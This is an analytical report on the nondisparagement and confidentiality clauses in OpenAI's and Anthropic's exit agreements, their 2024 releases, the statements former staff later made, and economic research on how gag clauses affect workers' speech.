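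### A threat that OpenAI never carried out

OpenAI repeatedly defended itself that week by saying it had never taken back anyone's vested equity. None of the reporting on the exit papers has found a case where it did, so the claim is probably true, but it is a poor measure of the threat's effect.

Most departing employees signed and then kept quiet, so OpenAI had little reason to punish anyone. Zero cancellations could mean either that the threat was an empty formality that everybody ignored or that it worked perfectly. Telling which would require looking at people who refused to sign or who broke their promise. OpenAI's statement, which Quartz also carried, referred to occasions "when people didn't sign the departure documents", so some people apparently refused, but the company didn't say how many.

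If the engineer with $2 million in units thought that speaking carried a 5% chance of losing them, the expected cost of speaking was $100,000, and she would speak only if it was worth more than that to her. In general, if her units are worth *L* and speaking is worth *B* to her, she will speak only if she thinks the chance of losing them is below *B/L*. If she would give up $10,000 for the freedom to criticise her old employer, she would have to put the risk below 0.5%.

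Even this understates the deterrent for most people, because losing nearly everything hurts more than the expected loss suggests. Economists often model caution about risk by assuming that each doubling of wealth is equally valuable (logarithmic utility). Under that assumption, if her total wealth were $2.5 million, including the units, she would pay about $193,000 to eliminate a 5% chance of losing the $2 million. That is nearly twice the expected loss.

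OpenAI's clean record could have reassured her only if she had known of many former employees who had openly criticised the company and kept their units. A rule of thumb in statistics is that if something has never happened in *n* independent trials, one can be about 95% confident that its probability is below 3/*n*. She would have needed about 60 such cases to put the risk below 5%, and about 600 to put it below 0.5%. Before May 2024 there were nowhere near that many, and Piper had been struck by how few former staff were talking. The cases wouldn't have been independent either, since a company might ignore 60 mild critics and go after the one whose story did real damage.

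The amount she could lose might also grow while she waited. The employee sale of February 2024 valued the company at $86 billion, and the sale that Clark reported in August 2025 valued it at $500 billion. If her units had risen in proportion, ignoring dilution, they would have been worth about $11.6 million by then, and a 5% risk of losing them would have had an expected cost of $580,000. She couldn't have known that in 2024, but people join startups because they hope for such gains.

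The threat carried little risk for OpenAI as long as nobody challenged it, but carrying it out would have invited a lawsuit and exposed the terms. At least one person signed because of the threat. Fortune (2024) quoted a former employee who had left a little over a year earlier and had signed only to avoid a loss.

People who refused to sign seem to have kept their units in the end, which counts in OpenAI's favour. Some of those who signed may have had no criticism to make, so the clause would have affected them little.

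### Whom OpenAI released

OpenAI told Vox on 22 May that it was contacting former employees who had signed "a standard exit agreement" and releasing them from their nondisparagement obligations. The standard form bound only the employee, so the release covered people who had signed it without changes. Bloomberg described them as a majority of past employees but gave no number. In its memo to them, OpenAI also said it would not enforce other nondisparagement or non-solicitation terms (promises not to recruit its staff) that they might have signed. A handful of former employees publicly confirmed receiving the memo.

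The former employees could now criticise OpenAI, but they could not disclose whatever they liked. The passages of the memo that reporters quoted concern equity, disparagement and recruitment. They don't lift the duty of confidentiality or restore the legal claims that people had waived. The engineer could call OpenAI reckless, but she still had to be careful about describing the unpublished test results that had led her to think so.

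Some observers doubted that a one-sided memo was binding, since nobody had signed a new contract. That worry seems overdone for the nondisparagement clause. If OpenAI told someone in writing that she was free to speak and then sued her for speaking, it would have a weak case before an arbitrator and would repeat the scandal.

The exception was more significant. OpenAI released former staff from their nondisparagement obligations "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". It didn't say how many mutual agreements existed or who held them. They probably belonged to people with enough bargaining power to make the company promise not to disparage them either, such as senior executives or departing employees whose lawyers had rewritten the standard agreement. If so, the exception left few people bound, but a disproportionate number of them had been present when OpenAI made its important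 decisions.

There is a reasonable case for treating these people differently. They had bargained for OpenAI's promise in return for their own, and if OpenAI had freed them, they could have criticized a company that was still barred from criticizing them. But OpenAI could have let them speak, either by waiving its own right while staying bound by its promise, or by offering each of them the chance to cancel both promises.

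Outsiders couldn't easily tell who was still bound. A former executive who stayed silent after 23 May might have had nothing to say, or she might have signed a mutual nondisparagement agreement and promised to keep its terms secret.

### Assurances about selling

OpenAI did not promise in any of its statements that week to let critics sell their units. Piper noticed this at once and wrote that the company should commit to not excluding anyone from a sale for refusing to sign or for criticising it. In an email he shared with CNBC, the former employee who wrote to OpenAI about exclusions in late May said that he and others could not yet "feel safe from retaliation against us via our vested equity".

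In June, OpenAI shared a document through the software that staff use to manage their equity. CNBC quoted its new rule that "all sellers (current and former service providers) will have the same sales limit". Together with the promises on forced redemption and on staff who had joined competitors, this rule removed most of the differences in treatment that had worried people. CNBC did not report a promise never to exclude a particular person, which was the first thing the former employee had asked about.

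OpenAI also kept its policy of giving current staff priority in oversubscribed sales, which could have mattered in the SoftBank sale that December. According to *Hundreds of OpenAI’s current and ex-employees are about to get a huge* (Goldman, 2024), $2 billion of stock was eligible for sale, $400 million more than SoftBank had agreed to buy. If everyone had tried to sell as much as they could, former employees would have had to absorb the shortfall. The rule depended on whether a person still worked at OpenAI, so it would have disadvantaged loyal and hostile former employees alike.

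Larry Albukerk, whose firm helps tech workers sell shares before their company goes public, told CNBC that an adversarial relationship with people who had left could damage morale, because current staff would notice and "employees are going to become ex-employees."

The June document also left out donation rounds, in which OpenAI had let current staff give vested equity to charity and gain a tax benefit. According to earlier internal messages, these rounds would probably be open "to active employees only". For an employee who had pledged much of her equity to charity, being excluded could be expensive, even if OpenAI took none of it.

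## Anthropic's severance clauses and their release

In June 2024, Anthropic was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard contracts while OpenAI was loosening its rules on share sales. Anthropic didn't announce the change. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, made it public.

### Habryka's post and the company's reply

Habryka wrote on LessWrong in mid-2024 that he was confident, based on private information, that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign nondisparagement agreements and keep them secret. He said the company had offered at least one person a "significant financial incentive" to promise never to say anything bad about it and never to reveal that promise. He didn't know of any threat to vested equity, but he thought the effect on public discussion was about as bad as at OpenAI.

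An Anthropic employee answered that they had reread their own contract and found nothing like this. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI's current staff could have said the same, because OpenAI's gag clauses came with the exit papers. A third worried that Habryka's source might have broken a promise of secrecy by talking to him. That may be so, but outsiders rarely learn about secret clauses any other way.

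Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied from a new and unverified account. Jack Clark, another co-founder, confirmed on X that the reply was the company's official position. The reply, which LessWrong keeps on the page *All of Sam McCandlish's Comments + Replies*, came down to four points:

- Anthropic had never tied nondisparagement to vested equity, which McCandlish said would be "highly unusual".
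- It had included nondisparagement terms by default in its severance agreements, and also in some employment contracts outside the US.
- It had concluded that this practice conflicted with its mission, and since 1 June it had been removing the terms from its standard agreements.
- Anyone who had signed was free to say so, and Anthropic would not enforce the clause against people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at the company.

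McCandlish didn't say what had prompted the review. It began nine days after OpenAI's memo to its former staff, so the scandal at OpenAI is the most likely cause.

It is hard to tell how many people the second point covers. McCandlish called these "narrow cases", and Habryka objected that a default term in every severance agreement sounded like the opposite of narrow. Another commenter replied that companies usually offer severance only to people they dismiss, and that one employee who left in mid-2023 said Anthropic had never offered him such an agreement. Habryka accepted that this made the description more accurate, then asked whether people who resigned had also received severance agreements. McCandlish's collected comments include neither an answer nor the number of people who signed.

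McCandlish had said that Anthropic's employment contracts in some countries outside the US included nondisparagement clauses, but the commenters paid little attention to this. Habryka even remarked afterward that asking for nondisparagement at the start of a job would be very weird, and that not even OpenAI had done it. Employment contracts normally take effect when the job starts, so by McCandlish's account Anthropic had done this. People on those contracts could not have refused the clause by turning down severance, and would have had to negotiate it away before they started or give up the job.

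### Whether the secrecy was "unclear"

McCandlish assured signers that they could now speak and apologized that "some previous agreements were unclear on this point". Habryka responded that this seemed to be "a straightforward lie". He wrote that the agreements he had seen said very clearly that the employee could not mention the nondisparagement clause.

Neel Nanda, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic for six months and left in mid-2022, confirmed that his agreement was explicit. When someone asked for the wording, he published two clauses in *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, including one in which both sides agreed to keep "the terms and existence of this agreement" confidential. Nanda also didn't think he was the person Habryka had in mind, which would mean Anthropic had made at least two secret agreements.

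Nobody seems to have published a complete Anthropic severance agreement, so Nanda's two clauses are the best evidence of what people signed. They may not be typical, because the text calls him a "Consultant" and cites British employment law. Anthropic's American staff probably signed a different form.

Most readers would have taken McCandlish's sentence to mean that no agreement had plainly required secrecy, which was false. The sentence could still have been literally true, since some agreements might have been unclear while others were explicit. Nanda wrote that he wouldn't be very surprised if McCandlish hadn't known about Nanda's agreement. That is plausible, and nothing public shows that McCandlish had read it, but he could easily have checked before issuing a statement for the whole company.

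In his second answer, McCandlish wrote: "We're not claiming that Anthropic never offered a confidential non-disparagement agreement." He added that anyone who had signed one was now free to say so, even if their contract required secrecy. Habryka asked him to state plainly that Anthropic had used such agreements, and McCandlish doesn't appear to have replied. Former employees now knew they could speak, but the company could have been more candid about its past.

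McCandlish also wrote that Anthropic would keep honouring its own obligations, for example under mutual agreements. A former employee with a mutual agreement could therefore reveal it and raise safety concerns while Anthropic remained bound not to disparage her.

### What Nanda signed and how he got out of it

In Nanda's nondisparagement clause, he and Anthropic each promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so he could not make a disparaging remark even if it was true. The clause still allowed him to make disclosures protected by British whistleblowing law, report crimes to the police or regulatory breaches to a regulator, and take part in their investigations. But if he had come to believe that Anthropic was lawfully building dangerous models too fast, he could not safely have told a journalist.

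Nanda received cash for signing and had no equity to lose. Anthropic also paid for an independent lawyer, who explained the agreement to him and negotiated some changes. Nanda thought this was unusual and to the company's credit. But he didn't contest the secret nondisparagement clause, and he later wrote that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely and hadn't seriously considered walking away. Even with good advice, employees can give up too much, because it is hard to know when they leave what they will want to say two years later.

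In June 2024 Nanda signed the right-to-warn letter, which asked AI companies not to use nondisparagement agreements against people with risk-related concerns. He was still bound by a nondisparagement agreement and could not disclose it.

Nanda asked Anthropic to release him after the LessWrong discussion began, and the company freed him from the nondisparagement and secrecy clauses. He encouraged others to ask too, but couldn't promise them the same result. Anthropic's announced exception for safety concerns covered everyone, whereas Nanda's full release was an individual decision. He had asked McCandlish whether the company would still enforce the agreements on other subjects, and why it didn't release past employees completely if such terms were wrong for future ones.

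The limits of the safety exception were also vague. After his release from the agreement, Nanda wrote that he was broadly a fan of Anthropic. His biggest criticism was that it might be worsening the race to build more capable AI and had not explained its position clearly in public. The first part is surely a safety concern. The second might be one too, but someone without a full release would have had to guess whether Anthropic agreed.

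### How the terms compare with OpenAI's

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What a person risked by refusing | Vested units or, in later papers, access to share sales | A severance payment |
| Whom the company asked | Departing staff generally | People offered severance, and some staff outside the US through their employment contracts |
| Secrecy | Covered the terms and the settlement amount | Covered the terms and existence of Nanda's agreement; unclear in some others, according to McCandlish |
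| Duration | No end date | No end date in Nanda's clauses |
| Release in 2024 | From all nondisparagement duties, except in mutual agreements | For everyone, on safety concerns and on mentioning the clause; for Nanda, from both clauses |

The agreements differed most in how much people stood to lose. In the earlier examples, a person with an ordinary severance agreement had $50,000 at stake, and an OpenAI engineer had $2 million in vested units. If each saw a 5% chance of losing the whole sum by giving an interview, the expected loss would be $2,500 for the first and $100,000 for the second. The $2,500 figure assumes that the company could recover only the severance payment. Nanda's clauses don't specify a penalty, so the actual loss could have been larger or smaller.

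The size of the payment also affects who signs. An Anthropic employee with a serious accusation could have turned down a few months' pay to make it, but at OpenAI even someone with a serious accusation had strong reasons to sign. So Habryka was probably wrong that the effect on public discussion was similarly bad. His argument about secrecy was stronger, since a reader who doesn't know that a former employee has sold her right to criticise may take her silence for approval, however much she was paid.

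Nanda's clauses were in some ways stricter than the OpenAI release. OpenAI required secrecy about the terms and the amount, which left some room to admit that an agreement existed, but Nanda could not admit even that. OpenAI's ban also covered only statements "reasonably calculated to harm" its reputation, while Nanda's clause had no such limit. But Nanda got a matching promise from Anthropic and a clearer right to report wrongdoing to the authorities. The Anthropic agreement was milder mainly because of what the company had put at stake.

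OpenAI's release excluded mutual agreements, so the same terms would have left Nanda bound, because his agreement was mutual. Anthropic made no exception for mutual agreements, but it promised everyone only the freedom to raise safety concerns.

Anthropic's release was easier for outsiders to follow than OpenAI's because people who had signed Anthropic's agreements were allowed, though not required, to say so. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* (2024), a post published after OpenAI began sending release emails, warned that OpenAI had probably not emailed everyone, since so few people had confirmed their release. It proposed a public spreadsheet where former staff could state that they were free of nondisparagement obligations, so that readers could see who might still be bound.

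### The defence that such terms are standard

The best defence of Anthropic in the LessWrong discussion came from a startup founder who had received two severance templates, one from an investor and one from a law firm. Both contained nondisparagement clauses and required the agreement's terms to be kept confidential, as did the first three templates he found on Google. He also quoted an estimate by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, that 70 to 80% of startups used similar nondisparagement terms, but this is weak evidence. Five templates are also a small sample, though they support McCandlish's description of the terms as standard.

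The founder also said that companies use the clauses because dismissals are often messy, and answering a former employee's public complaint may expose the company to a lawsuit or reveal confidential facts about other staff. Secrecy also stops colleagues from learning what the former employee was paid and demanding the same. These aims are legitimate and unrelated to AI safety. If a lawyer supplied the clauses and nobody at Anthropic thought about them, they are weak evidence that the company had something to hide.

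But the aims don't require clauses as broad as Nanda's. A company can keep the amount of a payment secret and still let the recipient say that she has promised not to criticise the company. Another commenter suggested a contract that would stop a dismissed employee from complaining about her dismissal, but let her disclose that restriction and criticise the company years later over something new.

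One commenter said he would judge Anthropic more harshly if it had insisted on a nondisparagement clause when a departing employee asked to remove it. A critic of Anthropic has since alleged that this happened at least once, but did not name the employee or publish any documents. If the allegation is true, Anthropic chose to keep the clause in that agreement and can't attribute it to an unread template.

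The strongest criticism is that Anthropic acted too slowly. It had good reason to examine its own contracts in May, when OpenAI's were in the news, and by 1 June it had started changing them. The startup founder argued that legal work takes time and that Anthropic's problem was much smaller than OpenAI's. That may explain the slow redrafting, but Anthropic could have told former employees in a short email that they were free to raise safety concerns. Nanda was still bound when the LessWrong discussion started. One commenter asked McCandlish why the company had waited until Habryka exposed the practice, and his collected comments don't answer that either.

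### The commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic later made the assurances a standing commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Since version 2.0 took effect on 15 October 2024, the policy has included a promise not to bind current, prospective or former staff to nondisparagement terms that "could impede or discourage" them from publicly raising safety concerns. If the company does offer an agreement with a nondisparagement clause, the clause will not prevent the person from raising such concerns or disclosing that the clause exists.

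Nanda's agreement would have violated both parts. It allowed him to go to the authorities but not to the public, and it required him to keep the agreement itself secret.

The commitment leaves Anthropic free to use nondisparagement clauses on other subjects. An engineer who signed one under the current policy could tell a newspaper that Anthropic had released a model before it was safe, but perhaps not that its managers bullied their staff. The commitment also doesn't mention nondisclosure clauses that protect technical information, so she might have to make her accusation without the test results that support it. And since Anthropic doesn't define "safety concerns", a cautious person might stay quiet about borderline issues. In that case, a clause could satisfy the commitment's second sentence and still discourage her in the way the first sentence forbids.

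Anthropic kept this commitment when it rewrote most of the policy in February 2026. Version 3.0 dropped Anthropic's promise to meet certain safety standards regardless of what its competitors did, but left the paragraph on employee agreements unchanged. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, repeats that paragraph word for word. This is not very surprising, because a company can let its former staff speak without falling behind its rivals.

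Some former employees may not know about it. Anthropic's web page tracking the policy (2026) summarises the updates up to May 2026 without mentioning nondisparagement. The policy is also voluntary, and the board can change it, although Anthropic has promised to publish any new version by the day it takes effect.

Outsiders can't easily check whether Anthropic's current contracts match the commitment, because the company hasn't published its severance template. Under version 3.4 of the policy, Anthropic will commission a third party about once a year to review whether it has followed the policy's "main procedural commitments". The policy doesn't specify whether these include the commitment on employee agreements. If they do, a reviewer could read the template and report on it without any former employee having to break a promise.

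## What former staff said, and who stayed silent

Daniel Kokotajlo could talk about OpenAI's exit papers because he had refused to sign them. He joined the company in 2022 as a governance researcher forecasting AI progress and quit in April 2024. In an email to his team, he wrote that he had "lost confidence that OpenAI will behave responsibly" as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

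Kokotajlo was prepared to forfeit all his vested equity, worth roughly $1.7 million, according to a June 2024 New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. TIME put the figure at about $2 million, a small difference given that the units had no market price. Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that the equity was probably at least 85% of his family's net worth. By that estimate and the lower valuation, losing it would have left them with $300,000 or less.

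Piper wrote in her first story that he had to surrender the money. He probably kept it in the end because of OpenAI's promise of 23 May, but when he made his decision in April, he had good reason to think the money was gone.

Kokotajlo also had no accusation ready to publish. He wrote that he wanted to stay able to criticise the company later, that he wasn't yet sure what he would want to say, and that media attention scared him a bit. He was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed on joining. Neel Nanda, who signed a nondisparagement agreement when he left Anthropic, later thought he had undervalued the ability to criticise his former employer.

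### People who signed and people OpenAI never asked

Few others have described their own decisions in any detail. The best account is a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, evidently by Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research. She signed the general release when she left OpenAI. As far as she could remember, she assumed the clause couldn't let OpenAI sue her for a true or reasonable statement because that would be "so absurd". She had sold all her equity in 2023 to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, and was pretty sure it had never occurred to her that OpenAI could claw it back or block the sale.

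She wrote that fear of a financial penalty had never affected her decisions, but that having signed the agreement probably had. She wanted AI companies to see her as someone who keeps her agreements, so that they would trust her with confidential information. The expected-loss calculations for the engineer with $2 million in units don't include this motive. Someone who had sold every unit and thought the clause harmless might still have held back a little for this reason.

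Jacob Hilton, who was under one of these agreements until OpenAI released him, thought some former colleagues might have felt quite constrained while others had never noticed the clause. He was guessing about other people, but the guess is plausible because the contract was so long and the deadline so short. He also pointed out that enforcing the clause would have looked extremely bad for OpenAI, so its effect depended mostly on how constrained people felt.

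OpenAI didn't ask every departing employee to sign a nondisparagement agreement. Geoffrey Irving, who became research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, left before any of his equity had vested, and OpenAI never offered him one. Gretchen Krueger, Cullen O'Keefe and Evan Hubinger also said the terms didn't apply to them, either because they hadn't signed or because they had never received the papers.

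At least once, OpenAI asked for silence where it had no equity to threaten, though Irving's case might suggest otherwise. Another commenter worked there in 2017, when OpenAI was purely a nonprofit and gave him no equity, and his exit agreement still contained a nondisparagement clause. The clause is therefore older than the threat to equity, which Jason Kwon dated to 2019. This makes it a little more likely that the clause began as ordinary legal caution and that OpenAI added the penalty later.

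### The LessWrong inquiry of 30 May 2024

A week after OpenAI's memo to former staff, LessWrong users tried to find out who was still bound by a nondisparagement agreement. They compiled an incomplete list of former OpenAI employees, partly from data on a site called AI Watch, and noted where those people now worked. Anyone who wasn't bound could comment or email, and the LessWrong users would update their public spreadsheet.

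They borrowed the idea from warrant canaries. A warrant canary is a statement by an internet company that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. The company takes the statement down if a demand arrives. Former staff had not posted statements in advance, so their version worked somewhat differently. Each person who announced that she was free of a nondisparagement agreement would make the silence of the others more conspicuous.

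The version of the post updated on 1 June 2024 estimated that over 500 people might have signed. Only five of them had publicly reported being released. The post also listed a total of seven people who had reported not being subject to the terms. That total is hard to reconcile with the five and with the names listed beside it, perhaps because the authors kept editing the post as replies came in. The figure of 500 is best read as a rough count of former staff, since the authors could not count signatures.

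They worried most about people who now held senior jobs in AI policy or safety evaluation, such as Paul Christiano, head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and Jade Leung, chief technology officer of its British counterpart. They argued that it was hard to trust people to evaluate or regulate AI while a contract stopped those people from criticising a leading AI company. They had no evidence that either Christiano or Leung had signed such a contract, and invited both to say so if they hadn't.

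Replies soon shortened the list. Irving, Chris Painter of METR and Remco Zwetsloot of the Horizon Institute for Public Service said they had never signed, and Barnes said OpenAI had released her. So at least three of the nine or more people originally named had never been bound. The error rate may have been lower among the remaining names, because people who had never signed could reply most easily. But working at OpenAI was clearly weak evidence that someone had signed.

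Hilton prompted another correction. The authors had written that the agreement prohibited any action that might damage OpenAI's finances, which would have made supporting many kinds of regulation a breach. Hilton replied that the ban on interfering with OpenAI's business relationships was meant only to stop people stealing those relationships. The authors added his objection on 1 June without conceding the point. His reading seems closer to the text, which lists relationships with employees, suppliers, investors and others but doesn't mention the company's value.

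A signer who breached the agreement was liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", on top of anything OpenAI could take back. The engineer in the earlier example could therefore have lost more than her $2 million in units.

Hilton also doubted that the clause constrained people much in these jobs, because officials and evaluators already avoid disparaging particular companies so as not to look partisan, and several of the posts required people to give up their equity. Others answered that an official who finds a reason to criticise OpenAI shouldn't have a private incentive to stay quiet, and that nobody can take a conflict of interest into account if she has promised to keep it secret. In that respect the secrecy was a problem even if no official ever softened a judgement.

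One commenter proposed a way to test whether OpenAI's nondisparagement clause had kept anyone silent. The test was to find someone in a position of trust who had said something bland about OpenAI and later turned out to have known something bad that the clause, rather than ordinary confidentiality, had kept them from saying. Nobody in the discussion gave an example.

### Why silence was hard to interpret

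Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of every 100 former employees have a serious criticism of their old company, and that half of those would voice it if they could. Among 100 people who are free to speak, 15 criticise the company and 85 stay quiet. Of those 85, 15 have a serious criticism, or about 18%. If a former employee who is free to speak says nothing, a reader can reasonably lower her estimate of the chance that they have a serious criticism from 30% to about 18%.

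If all 100 have signed a gag clause and none dares to break it, the share of critics among the silent is still 30%, so the reader should conclude nothing from the silence. But if the agreement is secret, she doesn't know whether they signed one. She'll probably assume they are free to speak, and be more reassured than she should be. If OpenAI's gag clauses had been public, they would still have kept criticism from her, but they wouldn't have misled her about how much of it there was.

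When OpenAI's human resources department emailed the man who had worked there in 2017 to free him from his nondisparagement clause, he wanted to acknowledge it publicly, but he noticed that he was still barred from revealing that the clause had existed. He wrote back to ask for permission, and OpenAI gave it. He thought he might have been unusually cautious, but also that others could be staying silent for the same reason.

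The email he received had lifted only his promises on disparagement and recruitment. Some staff who left later received a broader one stating that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce the Agreement". That presumably covered the secrecy clause too, so his difficulty may have affected only people who, like him, had left early or received the narrower email.

Five public reports among some 500 people were therefore poor evidence that OpenAI had released only a few. Piper joined the discussion with better evidence. She had spoken to around half a dozen former employees before the release, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. If OpenAI had released only half of its former staff, chosen at random, the chance that all six would be among them would have been one in 64. Her contacts weren't a random sample, but it's hard to see why OpenAI would have favoured people who talked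 to reporters.

Piper knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, except people with mutual agreements, who she said included Ilya Sutskever. People who had signed before 2019 didn't always get the email but could be released if they asked. Hilton gave more ordinary reasons for the silence, saying that most people don't want to attach their names to a controversy and aren't inclined to attack a former employer anyway. One of the post's authors still found it odd that so few people in policy jobs had spoken up, since they had the most to gain from clearing their names.

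### Speech before and after the release

William Saunders, who had worked on OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in February 2024. He posted a note on LessWrong about his work and answered "no comment" when someone asked why he had left. In June he signed the right-to-warn letter and told The New York Times that he hadn't joined OpenAI to put things into the world and fix them afterward. That September he testified before a Senate subcommittee about weaknesses in OpenAI's security.

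More former employees criticized OpenAI by name as time went on. Five named former employees signed the June 2024 letter. Twelve joined the April 2025 court brief, which Goldman reported accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots and betraying the mission that had attracted them. Hilton, Kokotajlo, Saunders and Carroll Wainwright did both. Less than two weeks after the brief, several of the twelve signed an open letter to OpenAI's nonprofit board and others opposing the company's planned restructuring, according to Fortune.

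Others spoke on their own. In January 2025, Steven Adler accused AI labs of taking a "very risky gamble" with humanity, Nolan (2025) reported in *Another OpenAI researcher quits*. According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, praised most of a company post on safety that March but accused OpenAI of rewriting the history of GPT-2, its 2019 language model.

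Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 and posted the next morning that the leading AI labs were overvalued and that eligible former colleagues should sell their shares while they could. Roytburg (2026) reported in *‘I’m just stuck’* that Ho held about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, which he couldn't sell until some time after the company's stock-market listing. He worried that their price might fall. Under the old terms, in early 2024, someone in his position would also have had to wonder whether he could lose the shares because of the post.

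OpenAI's release of former staff from the nondisparagement clause doesn't explain all of their public criticism. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products" on 17 May, six days before the memo. Kokotajlo had never accepted the clause. Some later critics left after OpenAI had removed it from its standard papers, so they had nothing to be released from. One was Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for the risks of very capable AI and left at the end of 2024.

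Hilton is the clearest case of the release removing a legal obstacle. He was bound until late May and signed the letter published on 4 June. If the clause silenced people, those who were never bound by it should have spoken sooner, and two of them did. Irving posted comments about OpenAI during the board crisis of November 2023 that a LessWrong reader took as proof that he was willing to disparage it, and Kokotajlo was openly explaining his resignation before the memo. Two people are far too few to measure the effect.

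The testimony at the 2026 trial is even less useful for this comparison. Witnesses have to answer a lawyer's questions under oath, and the old exit agreement already allowed people to comply with legal orders. According to RTÉ, Sutskever testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's directors that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying". His nondisparagement clause was mutual, so the 2024 release hadn't covered him.

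### What else changed in 2024

Kokotajlo was already free of the clause in April, but he made his most detailed public allegations in June. By then Vox's stories had made the subject news, and other former employees were willing to appear beside him. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who had advised the Facebook whistleblower Frances Haugen, represented the group without charge and later filed the 2025 brief. Legal advice was useful to Kokotajlo even though he had refused the exit papers, because he still had to work out what his original confidentiality agreement allowed.

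The number of former staff who could speak out also grew. Kokotajlo told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August 2024 nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had left within several months. If twice as many people leave, the number of critics doubles even if each person is no more likely than before to speak out. And the planned restructuring gave former staff something specific to oppose, which most of them hadn't had in 2023.

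Barnes thought that nondisparagement clauses did less to keep safety researchers quiet than other pressures, such as confidentiality agreements, researchers' wish to look neutral, and the informal power of AI companies. A company could collaborate less with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on staff. She thought a nondisparagement clause matters only for criticism based on public information, since confidentiality already covers anything a person saw at work. That is slightly too strong, because Kokotajlo's statement that he had lost confidence in OpenAI drew on two years inside the company and revealed nothing confidential. But she was right that people released from the clause still couldn't publish most of their evidence.

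The release probably freed a few people to say things they had long wanted to say. The press coverage, the free lawyer and the departures could explain most of the increase in criticism, and the public statements alone aren't enough to separate these causes.

### What former staff disclosed

Much of what these people said was opinion. The table lists their main factual disclosures and allegations, and who appears to have known of each one earlier.

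| Disclosure or allegation | Who made it public | Who probably knew already |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India before a joint safety board had approved it | Kokotajlo, June 2024 | The safety board, once the tests were under way |
| Altman agreed in 2023 that OpenAI should "pivot to safety", but little changed | Kokotajlo, June 2024 | Altman |
| Safety work was "rushed and not very solid" so that products could ship on time | A former employee, July 2024 | Presumably the managers who set the schedule |
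| Hundreds of employees could at times have bypassed access controls and stolen models, including GPT-4 | Saunders, September 2024 | Unclear |
| Altman denied to staff that he had known about the exit terms | Todor Markov, April 2025 | Staff at the meeting |
| Sutskever spent a year collecting evidence of Altman's dishonesty | Sutskever, May 2026 | The directors who received it |

The India test is the best documented. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine there in 2022, and that some OpenAI staff believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. He had heard that Microsoft hadn't obtained approval from the deployment safety board, which the two companies ran together to review new models. When the board found out, he said, it did nothing to stop a wider launch. A Microsoft spokesman said the tests hadn't used any OpenAI model.

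In an August letter to Altman, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote that Kokotajlo's account and press scrutiny had led Microsoft to reverse its false denial. Kokotajlo was one of the few who had refused to sign the nondisparagement agreement. Campbell gave a similar account of the test under oath in 2026. According to NeuronFeed, she thought that the model itself had posed minimal risk but that OpenAI needed to set strong precedents as the technology became more powerful.

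It is harder to tell whether the exit papers kept information from the nonprofit's directors. Natasha McCauley, who sat on the board until November 2023, testified that the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. She said their worries included concerns from OpenAI's senior leadership, whom the exit papers didn't yet bind. None of the disclosures in the table is known to have reached the board first through a former employee. Warren and Trahan asked OpenAI how many internal hotline reports it had passed up to the directors, which would help show how much the board was hearing from staff.

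The executives had set the schedules, received the complaints and watched people leave, so they probably knew most of this already.

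## Studies of gag clauses and silence at work

The public statements of former OpenAI staff cannot show how much the clause had silenced them, because too much else changed in 2024. Researchers would need to study many workers, including a comparison group whose clauses stayed in force. Nobody appears to have done this for AI companies, but economists have done it for ordinary employers. A few experimenters have also tested how people react to contract terms that carry no legal risk.

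### What workers wrote after three states limited gag clauses

*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) studies laws that took effect in California and New Jersey in 2019 and in Illinois in 2020. The laws stopped employers from using contracts to hide unlawful conduct at work, but still let them protect trade secrets. The economists treated nondisparagement and broad nondisclosure clauses together because employers often combine them. Their main analysis covers about 3.65 million reviews from 2015 to mid-2021 on Glassdoor, a website where current and former employees anonymously rate employers from one to five stars.

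Comparing ratings before and after a law would not be enough to measure its effect. Ratings in Illinois might have fallen in 2020 because of the pandemic, which also hit states without such a law. Subtracting the change in those other states accounts for the pandemic, but not for other workplace laws that the three states passed at about the same time. Those laws, including new harassment training, probably made jobs better and ratings higher.

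Sockin and colleagues therefore also compared industries. In a survey of 33,000 workers, nondisclosure clauses covered 70% of staff in professional and technical services but only 41% in construction. A law about gag clauses should have a larger effect in professional and technical services, while a law about training should affect both industries about equally. The table illustrates this comparison with invented changes in the average star rating.

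| Industry | Change in the three states | Change elsewhere | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professional services | −0.10 | +0.02 | −0.12 |
| Construction | −0.02 | +0.02 | −0.04 |

Professional services did worse than construction by 0.08 stars, which is the estimated effect of the extra clauses. The study's actual estimate implies a gap of about this size. For an industry with average coverage, roughly 60%, the estimated effect is 0.16 stars, or nearly 5% of the average rating. The 0.16-star figure assumes that the effect shrinks steadily to zero as coverage does, which is hard to check because no industry had coverage below 41%. The method also assumes that nothing else lowered ratings more in high-coverage industries in those states at that time. Ratings had moved mostly in parallel before the laws, which gives some support to this assumption.

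In an industry with average coverage, one-star reviews became about 16% more common. Workers wrote 8% more about their employers' drawbacks but no more about the advantages. Mentions of harassment rose by 22%, though only from 1.9% of reviews to about 2.3%. Critical reviewers also became less likely to hide their job titles, which is consistent with less fear of retaliation.

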